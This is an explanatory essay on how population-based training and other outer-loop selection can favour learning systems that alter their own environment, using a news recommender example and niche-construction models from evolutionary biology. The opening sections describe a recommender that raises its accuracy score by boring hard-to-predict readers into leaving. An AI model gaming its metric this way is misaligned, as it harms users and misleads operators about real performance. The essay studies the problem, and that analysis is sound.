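# When selection among learning systems favors changing the environment they are tested in

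## Learners, outer loops and environments that can be changed

Engineers often train several versions of a machine-learning system at once, score them, and keep or copy the best. This works much like natural selection, in which organisms change the environment that selects among them. A learning system can do the same if its outputs affect the data it later receives. It can then outscore the others by making its environment easier to do well in, without getting better at the task its designers had in mind. Evolutionary biologists call organisms' changes to their environment niche construction, and their theory offers a way to predict when similar effects should appear in learning systems.

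In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a news recommender whose operator scores it on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The score rises if the recommender gets better at predicting, but also if the users change so that those who remain are easier to predict.

Suppose a site has 100 readers who each click once a day. Fifty have regular habits, and the recommender predicts their clicks correctly 90% of the time. The other fifty are harder to predict, and its accuracy for them is 60%, which makes its overall accuracy 75%. One new version of the recommender improves to 66% on the difficult readers, which raises overall accuracy to 78%. Another version predicts no better than before, but its choice of articles bores half of the difficult readers into leaving. It predicts 60 of the remaining 75 readers' clicks correctly,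 so its accuracy is 80%. An operator who selects the more accurate version will choose the second one, and end up with fewer readers and worse predictions for the difficult readers who remain.

Krueger and colleagues regard this as a form of cheating, because the system has changed the task instead of solving it. They attribute the problem to the specification, in which the designers set accuracy as the goal but did not specify how to achieve it. The system can exploit this gap without a plan, as long as versions differ in how many difficult readers they lose and somebody selects among them for accuracy.

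### Inner loops, outer loops and population-based training

In the inner loop, which is ordinary training, the recommender shows an article, records the click, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. An outer loop compares whole learners, or the settings under which they train, and keeps or copies those that score best. The interval T is the number of inner-loop steps between two outer-loop steps.

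Engineers often use an outer loop to choose hyperparameters, the settings that the inner loop doesn't change, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Grid search trains a learner at every point on a fixed grid of settings, while random search samples them at random. In both cases, the engineer keeps the best result. An engineer tuning by hand uses the results of each run to choose settings for the next, and Bayesian optimization automates this process with a statistical model of which settings do well. Meta-learning is the broader term for using machine learning to find good learning algorithms. It includes hyperparameter search on a single task and methods that train across many tasks to find a learning rule that works on new ones.

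Population-based training (PBT) combines the parallel and sequential approaches. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). One cycle of a common version with ten learners runs as follows.

1. Each learner trains for T steps under its own hyperparameters.
2. The outer loop scores all ten and ranks them.
3. Each of the two lowest-ranked learners (the worst 20%) discards its parameters and hyperparameters and takes copies from a learner drawn at random from the top two.
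4. The outer loop perturbs the hyperparameters, for instance by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and training resumes.

Jaderberg and colleagues perturb only the learners that have just received a copy, while Krueger and colleagues perturb the whole population. The interval in Jaderberg and colleagues' experiments ranged from 2,000 steps in machine translation to one million to ten million steps in game playing.

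Two features of PBT matter for the recommender. The score in step 2 need not be the quantity that the inner loop optimizes, so the outer loop can reward something the inner loop never trained for. Step 3 copies both parameters and hyperparameters. Krueger and colleagues point out that this gives PBT more control over the outcome than Bayesian optimization, which affects the parameters only through the hyperparameters. If a learner's tendency to bore difficult readers is stored in its parameters, PBT can copy it intact many times within a single training run.

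PBT can still improve performance. Jaderberg and colleagues used it to raise the average score of one game-playing system from 93% to 106% of human performance. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) report that the method has seen little use in the later stages of language model training, and they apply it there with eight learners. On a set of logic puzzles, the population averaged 77.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for eight independent runs with the same computing budget. When both groups started from poorly chosen hyperparameters, the population averaged 76.4% and the independent runs 40.9%. Xu and colleagues selected among these learners on 229 held-out puzzles, where a learner's answer to one puzzle doesn't make the next one easier. In contrast, what the recommender shows its readers affects what they remember the next day and which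 of them stay.

### Shifts that a learner causes

Distributional shift is any change over time in the data a learner receives. A crash-prediction system trained on summer data will encounter snow in January regardless of its predictions. Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for shift that the learner's own outputs cause. In the recommender, ADS can take two forms. The mix of users may change, as when inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. Or the same users' interests may change. People who have seen a fake news story tend to find it more credible afterwards, and presumably click on more like it.

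ADS can be what the designers want. A system that warns drivers of an imminent collision causes them to brake, which prevents the predicted collision and shifts the data toward fewer crashes. But ADS can also do harm, as in a medical case that Krueger and colleagues cite, where a model predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Their risk was lower because doctors had been treating them more aggressively, so a hospital that relied on the prediction and relaxed their care would raise their risk.

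Both of these shifts make the original predictions less accurate, so a system scored on accuracy alone gains nothing by causing them. A system can therefore cause ADS without having an incentive to do so. Krueger and colleagues define several terms for discussing such incentives. An incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would raise the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner, given ample capacity and training, would come to show the behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* if the learner would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

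In the recommender, an incentive to drive readers away is present whenever some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others. Whether that incentive is revealed to the learner depends on the training method. Even then, the learner may not pursue it, because working out which articles repel which readers is too hard or because improving its predictions raises its score more. This makes it hard to test whether an incentive has been revealed, because when a learner behaves well, the incentive may be hidden from it or it may not yet have found out how to act on it.

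Hiding an incentive is also weaker than forbidding the behavior. A recommender with no incentive to change its readers' tastes may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer such a recommender to one with an incentive to keep tastes as they are, since readers also change their minds for good reasons.

### Why short-sighted training should hide the incentive

A myopic learner is one that trains only on its score at the current step. In reinforcement learning, where a learner acts and collects rewards over time, the usual target is a discounted sum of rewards,

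r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …,

in which the discount rate γ sets how much later rewards count. Setting γ to zero deletes everything after r(t).

Suppose that at step t a myopic recommender shows a dull article to a reader whose clicks are hard to predict, and predicts whether he will click. If he leaves, the audience becomes easier to predict from step t+1 onward, but the update at step t reduces only the error at step t. Training therefore doesn't push the recommender toward losing him. If showing the dull article also makes the prediction at step t slightly worse, training pushes against showing it. More generally, changing the environment can only reduce later errors, which a myopic learner is not trained to reduce.

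If an outer loop is added, it scores the learners at the end of the interval, after some readers have left. The learner that lost its difficult readers has an easier audience and therefore a higher score, and the outer loop copies it without any record of how it got that score. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, raised this possibility. The 2020 experiments, which used very small learners, found that adding PBT could be enough to reveal the incentive. An engineer who adds PBT to a well-behaved recommender only to tune its learning rate might therefore change its behavior, even if the measure of performance stays the same.

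### The beaver's dam

Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, argue that organisms help to make the environments they adapt to. They object to the standard account of adaptation, in which the environment poses a problem and natural selection finds the organisms that solve it, and compare that account to filing a key until it fits a lock. Beavers, for example, fell trees, dam streams and live in the resulting ponds. Such changes can also harm the species that makes them. White pines in New England cast such dense shade that their own seedlings cannot grow beneath them, and hardwoods replace them.

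They put the objection into equations, with O for the organism and E for the environment. In the lock-and-key picture,

dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(E).

In the original model, the organism evolves in response to the environment, and the environment changes by laws of its own. The replacement model changes the second equation to dE/dt = g(O, E), so the environment's change also depends on the organism, and neither equation can be solved without the other.

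*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) models PBT as fast learning inside each network combined with slower selection and mutation across the population. It connects the slow part to the replicator–mutator equations, which biologists use to track the frequencies of inherited types. Fitness in the model is F(θ, h), a function of a learner's parameters θ and hyperparameters h. This suits a fixed set of puzzles, but modeling the recommender would require F(θ, h, E), where E is the state of the readership, and an equation for how E responds to the learners.

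Richard Lewontin, a Harvard biologist, brought this view to attention in essays of the early 1980s, and John Odling-Smee at Oxford named it niche construction. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, also credit Odling-Smee with the concept of ecological inheritance, the passing of an altered environment to those who live in it later. A young beaver, for example, inherits a pond as well as its parents' genes. Laland and Sterelny (2006), in *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction*, note that families of beavers often maintain a dam for decades, which can be far longer than one beaver lives.

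Richard Dawkins had already described the dam as an extended phenotype, an adaptation that genes express outside the body. On this view, genes for building dams spread because dams help the beavers that carry those genes. Laland and colleagues accept this account but find it too narrow. The pond also changes selection on other beaver traits, from social behavior to vulnerability to disease, and it continues to do so after the builders die. The behavior that changes the environment also doesn't have to be genetic. When human groups took up starchy crops, farming selected for extra copies of a gene for digesting starch, even though farming itself isn't inherited through DNA. PBT blurs the distinction between learned and inherited behavior, since its copies keep whatever the original learned during training.

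Many biologists doubt that any of this calls for new theory. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), a joint paper by one advocate and four skeptics, quotes Dawkins as writing that "niche construction is a phrase that should be abandoned forthwith". All five agree that organisms alter their environments and that this can change selection. They disagree about whether niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right, on a par with natural selection, or one more source of the conditions under which natural selection operates. The answer matters little for learning systems, because either account allows an altered environment to change which learner wins. But one skeptical argument does apply to them, which is that selection reliably accumulates traits that raise fitness, whereas changes to the environment may help or harm whoever makes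 them. Parasites competing for a host's resources, for example, can kill it sooner than is good for any of them.

In Laland and colleagues' practical test, niche construction requires that an organism significantly modify its environment and that the modification influence selection on some recipient. Evolution by niche construction also requires that some recipient population evolve in response. The recommender can meet all three conditions. It changes the readership, the changed readership affects which learner scores best, and after a few rounds of copying the population may consist of different learners than it otherwise would.

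The recipient in this test can be different from the one that made the change. For example, a dam also shelters beavers that didn't help build it. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats model-written text that enters later training corpora as a case of niche construction. That text is equally available to a competitor's next model and to successors of the model that wrote it. If several recommenders take turns on one site, a learner that loses difficult readers today improves tomorrow's score for all of them, though it may bear any resulting loss alone. A learner with its own site keeps the whole benefit. When does selection among learners favor those that change the environment over those that are better at the task?

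## Population-genetic models: how an altered environment changes selection

The recommender changed its environment by boring its difficult readers into leaving, and it also gained from that change. In biology, one gene can change the environment while a different gene affects how well an organism does in it. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (1996) therefore modeled the two separately in *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction*. In their model, one gene affects how much of a resource the population makes, and another affects how well an organism does at a given level of that resource.

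### The two-locus model

A locus is a position on a chromosome, and alleles are alternative versions of the gene at that position. At the first locus, allele E makes the resource and allele e doesn't. At the second, allele A does better when the resource is abundant and allele a does better when it is scarce. Every organism carries two copies of each gene, so at the second locus it is AA, Aa or aa. The amount of the resource, R, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (saturation).

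Kwa-speaking farmers in West Africa provide a real case, although the trait that alters their environment is a custom, not a gene. They cut clearings in the forest to grow yams, which left more standing water after rain, and malaria-carrying mosquitoes bred in it. The sickle-cell allele, one copy of which protects against malaria, then became more common. Neighboring peoples who farmed differently don't show the same increase. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2001), in *Cultural niche construction and human evolution*, argue that comparing yam growing with the frequency of the allele would not reveal a clear relationship, because selection on the allele depends on the amount of standing water, which also depends on rainfall.

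In the 1996 model, R is simply the average frequency of E over the last n generations. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (1999), in *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology*, added processes that the organisms don't control. The amount of the resource in generation t is then

R(t) = λ₁·R(t−1)·(1 − γ·p(t)) + λ₂·p(t) + λ₃,

where

- p(t) is the frequency of allele E in generation t;
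- λ₁ is the share of the previous generation's resource that survives natural depletion, such as evaporation;
- λ₂ is how much the carriers of E add;
- λ₃ is natural renewal, such as rainfall;
- γ is how much the carriers of E use up, in versions where they deplete the resource instead of adding to it.

Either λ₂ or γ is zero, and the three λs add up to at most 1, which keeps R between 0 and 1.

With λ₁ = 0.9, λ₂ = 0.08, λ₃ = 0.02 and γ = 0, R settles at λ₃/(1 − λ₁) = 0.2 if nobody carries E, because renewal balances depletion at that level. If E then suddenly becomes universal (p = 1), R rises to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.28 in the next generation. Over the following four generations it rises to 0.35, 0.42, 0.48 and 0.53, and it continues to approach 1.

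The other half of the model is fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring relative to others. Han and Hui (2014), in *Niche Construction on Environmental Gradients*, restate it as a fixed part plus a part that depends on the resource:

fitness = (fixed effect of locus E) × (fixed effect of locus A) + ε·f(R).

The fixed effects are the effects on fitness unrelated to the resource, and they all equal 1 if neither gene affects fitness in other ways. The function f(R) is R for AA, √(R(1−R)) for Aa, and 1−R for aa. The coefficient ε sets how strongly the resource affects fitness. The fitness values below are for ε = 0.3 with all fixed effects equal to 1.

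| R | AA | Aa | aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 1.12 | 1.06 |

Selection favors a when R is below 0.5 and A when R is above it. Han and Hui placed the model on a grid of 200 by 200 cells in which natural renewal increased steadily from bottom to top. Even this smooth gradient produced sharp boundaries between bands of genotypes. When they made niche construction stronger, the boundaries moved toward the poorer end, so genotypes suited to a rich environment took over cells that would otherwise have been too poor for them.

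The choice of f produces the switch at exactly 0.5. It also gives Aa and aa the same fitness when R reaches 1, so a rare A allele, which is nearly always in an Aa organism, gains almost nothing from an environment that suits it perfectly. These details shouldn't be carried over to learning systems, but the general structure can be. In the recommender, R could stand for the share of readers with regular habits, E for a tendency to drive the others away, and A for a way of predicting that works best on regular readers.

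Nothing in these equations yet favors E. The whole population draws on the same resource, so organisms that carry e get as much of it as those that carry E. If E has no other effect on fitness, and A is equally common among carriers of E and of e, the frequency of E doesn't change. In this simplest case, altering the environment affects selection only on other traits, here A.

### Lags, momentum and inertia

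Suppose E spreads for an unrelated reason, for example because it also protects against a disease. In the run above, R was still 0.48 four generations after E became universal, so selection kept favoring a during that time. The length of this time lag depends on how much of the resource carries over. With λ₁ = 0.7, λ₂ = 0.2 and λ₃ = 0.1, R starts at one third and passes 0.5 after one generation. In the 1996 version, the lag comes from averaging. If n is 10 and E goes from absent to universal, R rises by 0.1 per generation and doesn't pass 0.5 until the sixth.

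The same delay also produces momentum. If R builds up to 1 in the slow example and E is then removed altogether, R falls to 0.92, 0.85, 0.78 and so on. It stays above 0.5 for nine generations, so allele A continues to spread for that long after the last organism that made the resource has died. Laland and Sterelny define momentum as continued evolution in the original direction after selection has stopped or reversed, which here means selection on the gene that makes the resource.

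They use "inertia" to mean that selection produces no noticeable response for some generations, or that a population takes unusually long to leave an equilibrium. Inertia arises partly because selection is weak when R has only just passed the switch. At R = 0.53, the fitness of AA is 1.159 and that of aa is 1.141, a difference of less than 2%. A has also been declining while R was low, so few copies remain to benefit. In the 2001 version, where people learn the environment-altering practice from their parents and the practice spreads slowly, Laland and colleagues found that A could fall below one copy in ten million before it recovered. A small population would probably lose A by chance before it could recover.

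These delays make it hard to find the cause of a change from a single sample. Someone who sampled the population five generations after E disappeared would find A spreading and no organism making the resource that A depends on. A short trial might also end before the altered environment had changed which allele was spreading.

### How a harmful allele can become fixed

In the two-locus model, an otherwise harmful allele can become fixed, meaning that it replaces every alternative in the population. Suppose that AA organisms have a 5% disadvantage unrelated to the resource, so their fixed effect is 0.95 instead of 1. At R = 0.2, their fitness is 1.01, compared with 1.24 for aa, and selection removes A. At R = 0.8, their fitness is 1.19, compared with 1.12 for Aa and 1.06 for aa, and A spreads to fixation.

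Selection is still working here, because A is the better allele at R = 0.8. A is harmful only relative to the earlier environment. But the outcome can outlast the conditions that produced it. If E later disappears and R returns to 0.2, every organism has a fitness of 1.01, while an aa organism would have 1.24. The population can't recover until mutation or migration reintroduces the a allele. An outer loop could leave an operator in a similar position. After a few rounds of copying, every recommender might predict only regular readers well, and none would suit the original audience if it returned.

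In *Runaway cultural niche construction*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2011) simulated populations in which E was a practice that children learned from their parents, while A remained a gene. If children with one practicing parent took up the practice 55% of the time, A nearly always became fixed, even with a fairly large fitness disadvantage of about 10%. This happened whether the organisms interacted only with their neighbors or with the whole population.

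### Traits that are carried along

In the models described so far, E has needed outside help to spread. Silver and Di Paolo (2006), in *Spatial effects favour the evolution of niche construction*, found that E can spread without it if organisms interact locally. They put the two-locus model on a grid and gave each location its own level of the resource. Across a broad range of conditions, the environment-altering allele drove itself to fixation.

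It did so through a statistical association between the two genes, which geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. Suppose for simplicity that each organism carries one copy of each gene, and that half carry E and half carry e. Carriers of A leave 10% more offspring, and E has no effect of its own. If half of the E carriers and half of the e carriers have A, both groups grow by 5% and the frequency of E stays at 50%. But if 80% of the E carriers and only 20% of the e carriers have A, the E group grows by 8% and the e group by 2%. E then rises to 51.4% in one generation because of its association with A, an effect called hitchhiking.

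In a well-mixed population, mating keeps reshuffling the genes, so the association soon disappears. Rendell and colleagues, who adopted Silver and Di Paolo's spatial method, explain how local interaction maintains it. Their 60-by-60 grid wrapped around at the edges, and each cell held one organism. Each organism mated with one of its eight neighbors. Surviving offspring settled in or next to a parent's cell. The process runs in four steps.

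1. By chance, several carriers of E end up next to one another.
2. R rises in their cells but not elsewhere.
3. Selection favors A in those cells and a in the cells around them, so E comes to occur mostly together with A, and e with a.
4. Organisms with both E and A leave more offspring inside the cluster, and some of these settle at its edge, where they raise R further out.

A cluster grows only if it is above a critical size. The ring of cells just outside a small cluster is much larger than the cluster, so more aa offspring move into the boundary from outside than AA offspring from inside. In larger clusters, the two numbers are closer, and the resource made at the boundary can give A the advantage. Rendell and colleagues also ran controls in which organisms mated and settled anywhere on the grid. The association didn't form in these controls, and E generally ended up at lower frequencies.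 When the practice reduced its carriers' fitness by 5%, local interaction still helped it, though less. At 10%, the local and well-mixed populations had similar results.

The parameter values in these simulations favor E. With λ₁ = 0.7, λ₂ = 0.2 and λ₃ = 0.1, an AA organism in a fully altered environment has a fitness of 1.3, while an aa organism in an unaltered one has a fitness of 1.2. Rendell and colleagues point out this asymmetry and warn that E and A no longer spread together with other values. Their results therefore show that hitchhiking can happen but provide little evidence of how often it does.

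Hitchhiking also stops once A is fixed, because carriers of E and e then have A equally often and E gains nothing more. Rendell and colleagues saw this when they added a second gene, whose allele B made people who followed practice E produce more of the resource. B spread only within a narrow range of low λ₂ values. With a higher λ₂, the resource saturated and A became fixed before B had become associated with it, and with a lower λ₂, neither E nor A became established. *Negative niche construction favors the evolution of cooperation* (2016) deals with a related case, in which cooperation hitchhikes on other useful adaptations. Cooperation continues to spread only while new adaptations are available, which requires an environment that keeps changing.

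A second limit comes from organisms that carry A but not E. They benefit from the resource without helping to make it, and if making it reduces fitness, they can displace the organisms that make it. *Pleiotropy allows the evolutionary maintenance of positive niche construction*, a summary of modeling work from the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis research program, proposes that construction can survive such free-riders if the same genes both alter the environment and use the result, because the two traits then can't be inherited separately.

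Selection favors some traits and carries others along with them. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that every organism had the same allele at locus A. If E still spread, selection would be favoring it for its own effects, but if it stopped, E had been spreading only because it was associated with a favored allele at A. This distinction is less clear in the spatial model than in ordinary hitchhiking, where a neutral gene happens to sit next to a useful one. In the spatial model, E creates the conditions that make the allele at A useful, and because offspring settle nearby, they inherit both the altered environment and the allele suited to it.

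For learning systems, this distinction matters when an engineer finds a population full of learners that drive readers away. The outer loop may have rewarded driving readers away because the remaining audience was easier to predict. Or it may have copied those learners because they were also the best at predicting regular readers. The second happens more easily under PBT than in sexual organisms, because PBT copies all of a learner's parameters together without reshuffling them. Only in the second case would the behavior stop spreading once every learner predicted regular readers equally well.

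### Is this a new theory?

The skeptics among Scott-Phillips and colleagues deny that niche construction is itself an evolutionary process. They reserve that term for natural selection, random drift, mutation and migration, which all change gene frequencies. They would change their minds if niche construction theory predicted something that standard theory could not explain, but they don't believe it can.

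Manan Gupta and four colleagues put the case more harshly in 2017. According to a summary by IISER Pune, an Indian research institute, they argued that niche construction is already part of standard theory and that selection is a much more important process. They called the findings of the formal models "neither surprising nor unexpected". Feldman, Odling-Smee and Laland (2017) responded angrily in *Why Gupta et al.'s critique of niche construction theory is off target*, but conceded much of the point about the mathematics. They wrote that their models use standard methods from population genetics and ecology, so it is no surprise if existing work anticipated some of the results. They counted about 30 to 40 mathematical papers that draw on the theory, out of more than a thousand articles on niche construction, and argued that the theory's value lies mainly in the research it inspires.

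Laland and Sterelny had already replied to several of these objections in 2006. They argue that whether something counts as a process or a background condition depends on the question being studied. For example, eucalyptus trees promote fires that keep Australian woodland open. A biologist who studies how small marsupials respond to foxes can treat the open woodland as given, but one who studies how eucalypts adapted as Australia became drier cannot. They also reject the view that niche construction is merely an effect of genes that selection favored earlier. Dairy farming spread before the gene variants that let adults digest milk, and no gene for dairy farming exists. In one model they cite, those variants could become common within the 300 or so generations available only if the children of milk drinkers very reliably became milk drinkers.

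The skeptics can accept the dairy case too, since they say that farming changed the environment and natural selection then responded to that change. Laland, the advocate on the joint paper, agrees with them that niche construction theory isn't strictly necessary for making predictions about nature, but he claims that biologists are more likely to notice certain effects if they use it.

Fogarty and Wade (2022), in *Niche construction in quantitative traits*, compare niche construction with established theory on how one organism's genes affect another's traits. That theory usually requires both organisms to be alive at the same time. In their own model, an organism's trait also depends on what organisms in earlier generations did to a shared resource, whether or not those organisms were its ancestors. The contribution from τ generations ago is multiplied by μ^τ, where μ is below 1. If μ is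 0.9, what organisms did ten generations ago counts for about 35% as much as what they do today. Fogarty and Wade note that other frameworks include some of these elements but don't combine them.

Skeptics mainly argue that the two-locus results follow from standard population genetics. If they are right, one can use the results to predict what an outer loop will select without accepting any larger claim about how evolution works. In these models, lags and momentum arise when an altered environment outlasts the organisms that altered it. A trait that would be selected against in the original environment can spread in the altered one. A trait that alters the environment can also spread without any direct advantage if it stays associated with traits that the new environment favors.

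The earlier models show how a gene that alters the environment changes selection on other genes. The dispute also leaves open Lehmann's (2007) question of why selection would favor the altering gene itself, especially if it reduces its carrier's fitness and the benefits come only after the carrier has died. The answer depends on who inherits the altered environment.

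## Population-genetic models: when altering the environment pays

A beaver that spends energy on a dam has less left for raising young, and much of the benefit may go to animals that live in the pond after it has died. Selection on dam-building genes therefore depends on how often those later animals carry the same genes. *The moulding of intra-specific diversity by selection under ecological inheritance*, by Prigent and Mullon, cites the evolutionary biologists Richard Dawkins and Edmund Brodie for the general principle that selection can shape a gene's effects on later generations only if the gene is statistically associated with the environment it alters. A gene for building good nests, for example, spreads if its copies keep ending up in good nests while rival genes end up in bad ones. This association is between a gene and the places its carriers have altered, rather than between two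 genes as in the two-locus models.

### Lehmann's condition

*The adaptive dynamics of niche constructing traits in spatially subdivided populations* (Lehmann, 2007) models a population that lives in separate patches, each with its own environment and room for N adults. The adults produce very many juveniles and then die. Each juvenile stays or moves to another patch, and N juveniles per patch survive to adulthood. The number of juveniles an adult produces depends on its environment, which depends on what earlier adults did.

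Suppose a mutation makes its carriers alter the environment slightly more than others do. Whether it spreads depends on the sum of its effects on how many copies of it the population contains. We can calculate this sum in four steps.

1. The trait changes the carrier's own output of juveniles by a proportion s. This is negative if the trait costs the carrier more than it brings in during its lifetime.
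2. The altered environment also changes the output of individuals who live k patches away t generations later. Their combined change is s(k,t).
3. These changes affect the mutation only if the recipients carry it. P(k,t) is the chance that a recipient inherited its gene from someone in the carrier's patch. Since N adults lived there, the chance that it descends from the carrier itself is P(k,t)/N.
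4. Multiplying each effect by that chance, and adding up over all distances and later generations, gives the total.

The mutation spreads if

s + (1/N) Σ s(k,t)·P(k,t) > 0,

where the sum runs over every k and over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The sum leaves out the carrier's contemporaries, even those who are relatives, and includes later relatives only if they descend from the carrier, so a great-niece adds nothing. This is because each patch has a fixed number of places. If the trait helps a neighbor produce more juveniles, those juveniles displace others nearby, many of which also carry the mutation. Lehmann shows that these losses exactly cancel the gains from helping contemporaries and later relatives who aren't descendants. A trait that reduces its carrier's own output can therefore spread only through benefits to the carrier's descendants.

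### When everyone mixes

If juveniles settle at random among a very large number of patches, a later occupant of any given patch has almost no chance of being descended from the carrier. The whole sum then disappears, leaving only s. If building a dam left the builder with 1% fewer young but doubled the number produced by every later occupant for a century, a gene for building would still lose to a gene for not building, because carriers of either gene would be equally likely to live behind the dam.

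By the same reasoning, a trait that raises its carrier's own output spreads in a fully mixed population however much it harms later generations. Lehmann points out that such a trait can become universal even if it eventually drives the population extinct, which biologists call evolutionary suicide.

Full mixing doesn't prevent organisms from evolving to alter their environment when doing so pays within their own lifetimes. Borger, Czuppon and Dammhahn, in *The evolution of niche construction in social species*, simulated 5,000 individuals that settled at random in each generation, in patches that kept no trace of earlier occupants. Their model resembles burying beetles, several of which may bury the same mouse carcass and lay their eggs in it. Each individual spends a share x of its energy on improving its patch, and then breeds there. Its fitness is

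(1 − (distance of the patch from the optimum)²) × (1 − x^c),

where c determines how costly small efforts are. At c = 2, spending a tenth of one's energy lowers fitness by 1%, and niche construction readily evolved in groups of every size tested. At c = 1, the same effort lowers fitness by 10%, and construction evolved only if the untouched patch was at least 0.42 away from the optimum on a scale from 0 to 1. That threshold was the same for groups as for individuals living alone. In larger groups each member did less, but the group as a whole did more.

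Borger and colleagues attribute the result to competition between groups, since members of groups without cheaters left more offspring than members of groups with cheaters. Lehmann's condition suggests a simpler reason: the builder improves the patch where it is about to breed, so s is positive for small efforts and the trait can spread even if it helps no relatives.

### A worked example with separate patches

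This example applies Lehmann's formula to a simpler case than the ones he works out. Each patch holds one adult. A juvenile leaves its patch with probability m and settles in one of very many others. A carrier gives up a proportion C of its own output to improve its patch. As a result, the occupant t generations later produces B(1−d)^t more juveniles, where d is the share of the improvement that decays each generation.

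The chance that the occupant after t generations descends from the carrier is (1−m)^t, because each generation in between must have stayed. Multiplying the benefit by this chance gives B·x^t, with x = (1−m)(1−d). Adding up over all later generations shows that the trait spreads if

C < B·x/(1−x).

Let B be 10% and let d and m both be 0.5. The next occupant produces 5% more juveniles and has a 50% chance of being the carrier's descendant, which contributes 2.5%. The one after that produces 2.5% more and has a 25% chance, which contributes about 0.6%. The series adds up to 3.3%, so the trait spreads if it reduces the carrier's own output by less than 3.3%.

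| Chance of leaving (m) | Highest cost if d = 0.1 | Highest cost if d = 0.5 | Highest cost if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 9B | B | 0.11B |
| 0.1 | 4.26B | 0.82B | 0.10B |
| 0.5 | 0.82B | 0.33B | 0.05B |
| 0.9 | 0.10B | 0.05B | 0.01B |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is only a limiting case, because if no individuals left their patch, no lineage could take over another patch and the trait could not spread.

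Dispersal and decay have the same effect in this formula. Selection can favor a trait with the same fitness penalty whether the improvement it makes to the environment decays by 10% per generation and half the juveniles leave, or decays by half and 10% leave. Making the environment revert faster would therefore weaken selection for such a trait just as much as making its carriers disperse more often. This also matters for learners that share or change environments.

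The largest fitness loss at which altering the environment is still favored also depends on the number of adults per patch. If ten adults share a patch and divide the same total benefit, each is only a tenth as likely as before to descend from the carrier, and the limit falls to a tenth of its previous value. But if all ten enjoy the full benefit, as they might with shelter from the wind, the limit doesn't change.

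The formula also covers traits that help the carrier now and harm later occupants. Suppose a trait raises its carrier's output by 2% and lowers later occupants' output by as much as the improvement above raised it. At m = 0.5, the carrier's lineage loses 3.3% in later generations, so selection removes the trait. At m = 0.8, it loses only 1.1%, so the trait spreads. More dispersal therefore weakens selection for improvements that disadvantage the carrier, and it also weakens selection against damage that benefits the carrier in the short term.

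In many species, juveniles that leave don't go far. Lehmann treats a line of descent as a random walk from its starting patch. If dispersal distances along a row of patches have a variance of 1, the chance that a later occupant of the original patch descends from an individual that lived there is about 40% after one generation, 20% after four and 4% after a hundred. In the example above, where half of the juveniles leave for random patches, the chance is below 0.1% after ten generations. Long-lasting changes are therefore worth more to a lineage that spreads slowly than to one whose members disperse to random patches.

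### Leaving food for later generations

Lehmann's main example is about restraint. The organisms feed on a resource such as water or nitrogen along a row of patches, and a mutation makes its carriers consume slightly less. Let r be the rate at which the resource renews itself, δ the share that disappears naturally in each generation, and a the share that each individual consumes. Consumption may also interfere with renewal, to a degree i. The resource then settles at

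E = r(1 − i·a·N)/(δ + a·N).

Lehmann sets r to 0.1, δ to 0.01 and N to 1, so the resource settles at 10 if nobody consumes any. If each individual consumes a tenth of it (a = 0.1) and i is 2, the resource settles at 0.73.

A carrier that consumes slightly less gives up an amount proportional to E and raises the later supply by an amount proportional to E + r·i. With the numbers above, each unit it leaves adds about 1.28 units to that supply. If i is zero, each unit left adds only one unit, some of which decays or goes to individuals who aren't the carrier's descendants. Restraint then can't evolve, and selection drives the resource to extinction.

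For restraint to evolve, it must therefore create a surplus, and enough of that surplus must reach the carrier's descendants. Lehmann finds that restraint is harder to evolve if juveniles disperse further, if the resource decays faster, or if adults forage over a wider area, since they leave food in patches where few of their descendants will live. If δ is 1, nothing carries over and restraint never evolves. Lehmann suggests that the mobility of pastoral peoples hinders selection for conserving resources and that permanent settlements are more favorable to it, but he doesn't test either idea.

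### When costly harm pays

When the number of patches, D, is finite, the weight on each later effect changes from P(k,t)/N to (P(k,t) − 1/D)/N. The subtracted term, 1/D, is the value P(k,t) would have if everyone mixed freely. Individuals who are less likely than this to descend from the carrier have a negative weight, and harming them helps the carrier's lineage because they compete with it for a fixed number of places.

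Suppose ten patches hold one adult each, and the next occupant of a distant patch has only a 2% chance of descending from the carrier. That occupant's weight is 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08. A toxin that reduces the occupant's output by 10% then adds 0.8% to the carrier's side of the sum, apart from a small correction to the carrier's own cost. Lehmann mentions as possible cases bacteria whose toxins may outlast them and plants that release chemicals that inhibit their neighbors' growth.

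In *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, Mullon, Peña and Lehmann (2024) report that this kind of harm "readily evolves" in their model. They define spite as a trait that lowers the fitness of both its carrier and others. In earlier models, spiteful individuals usually had to recognize and spare their relatives, but in this one they harm whoever later lives in the affected places.

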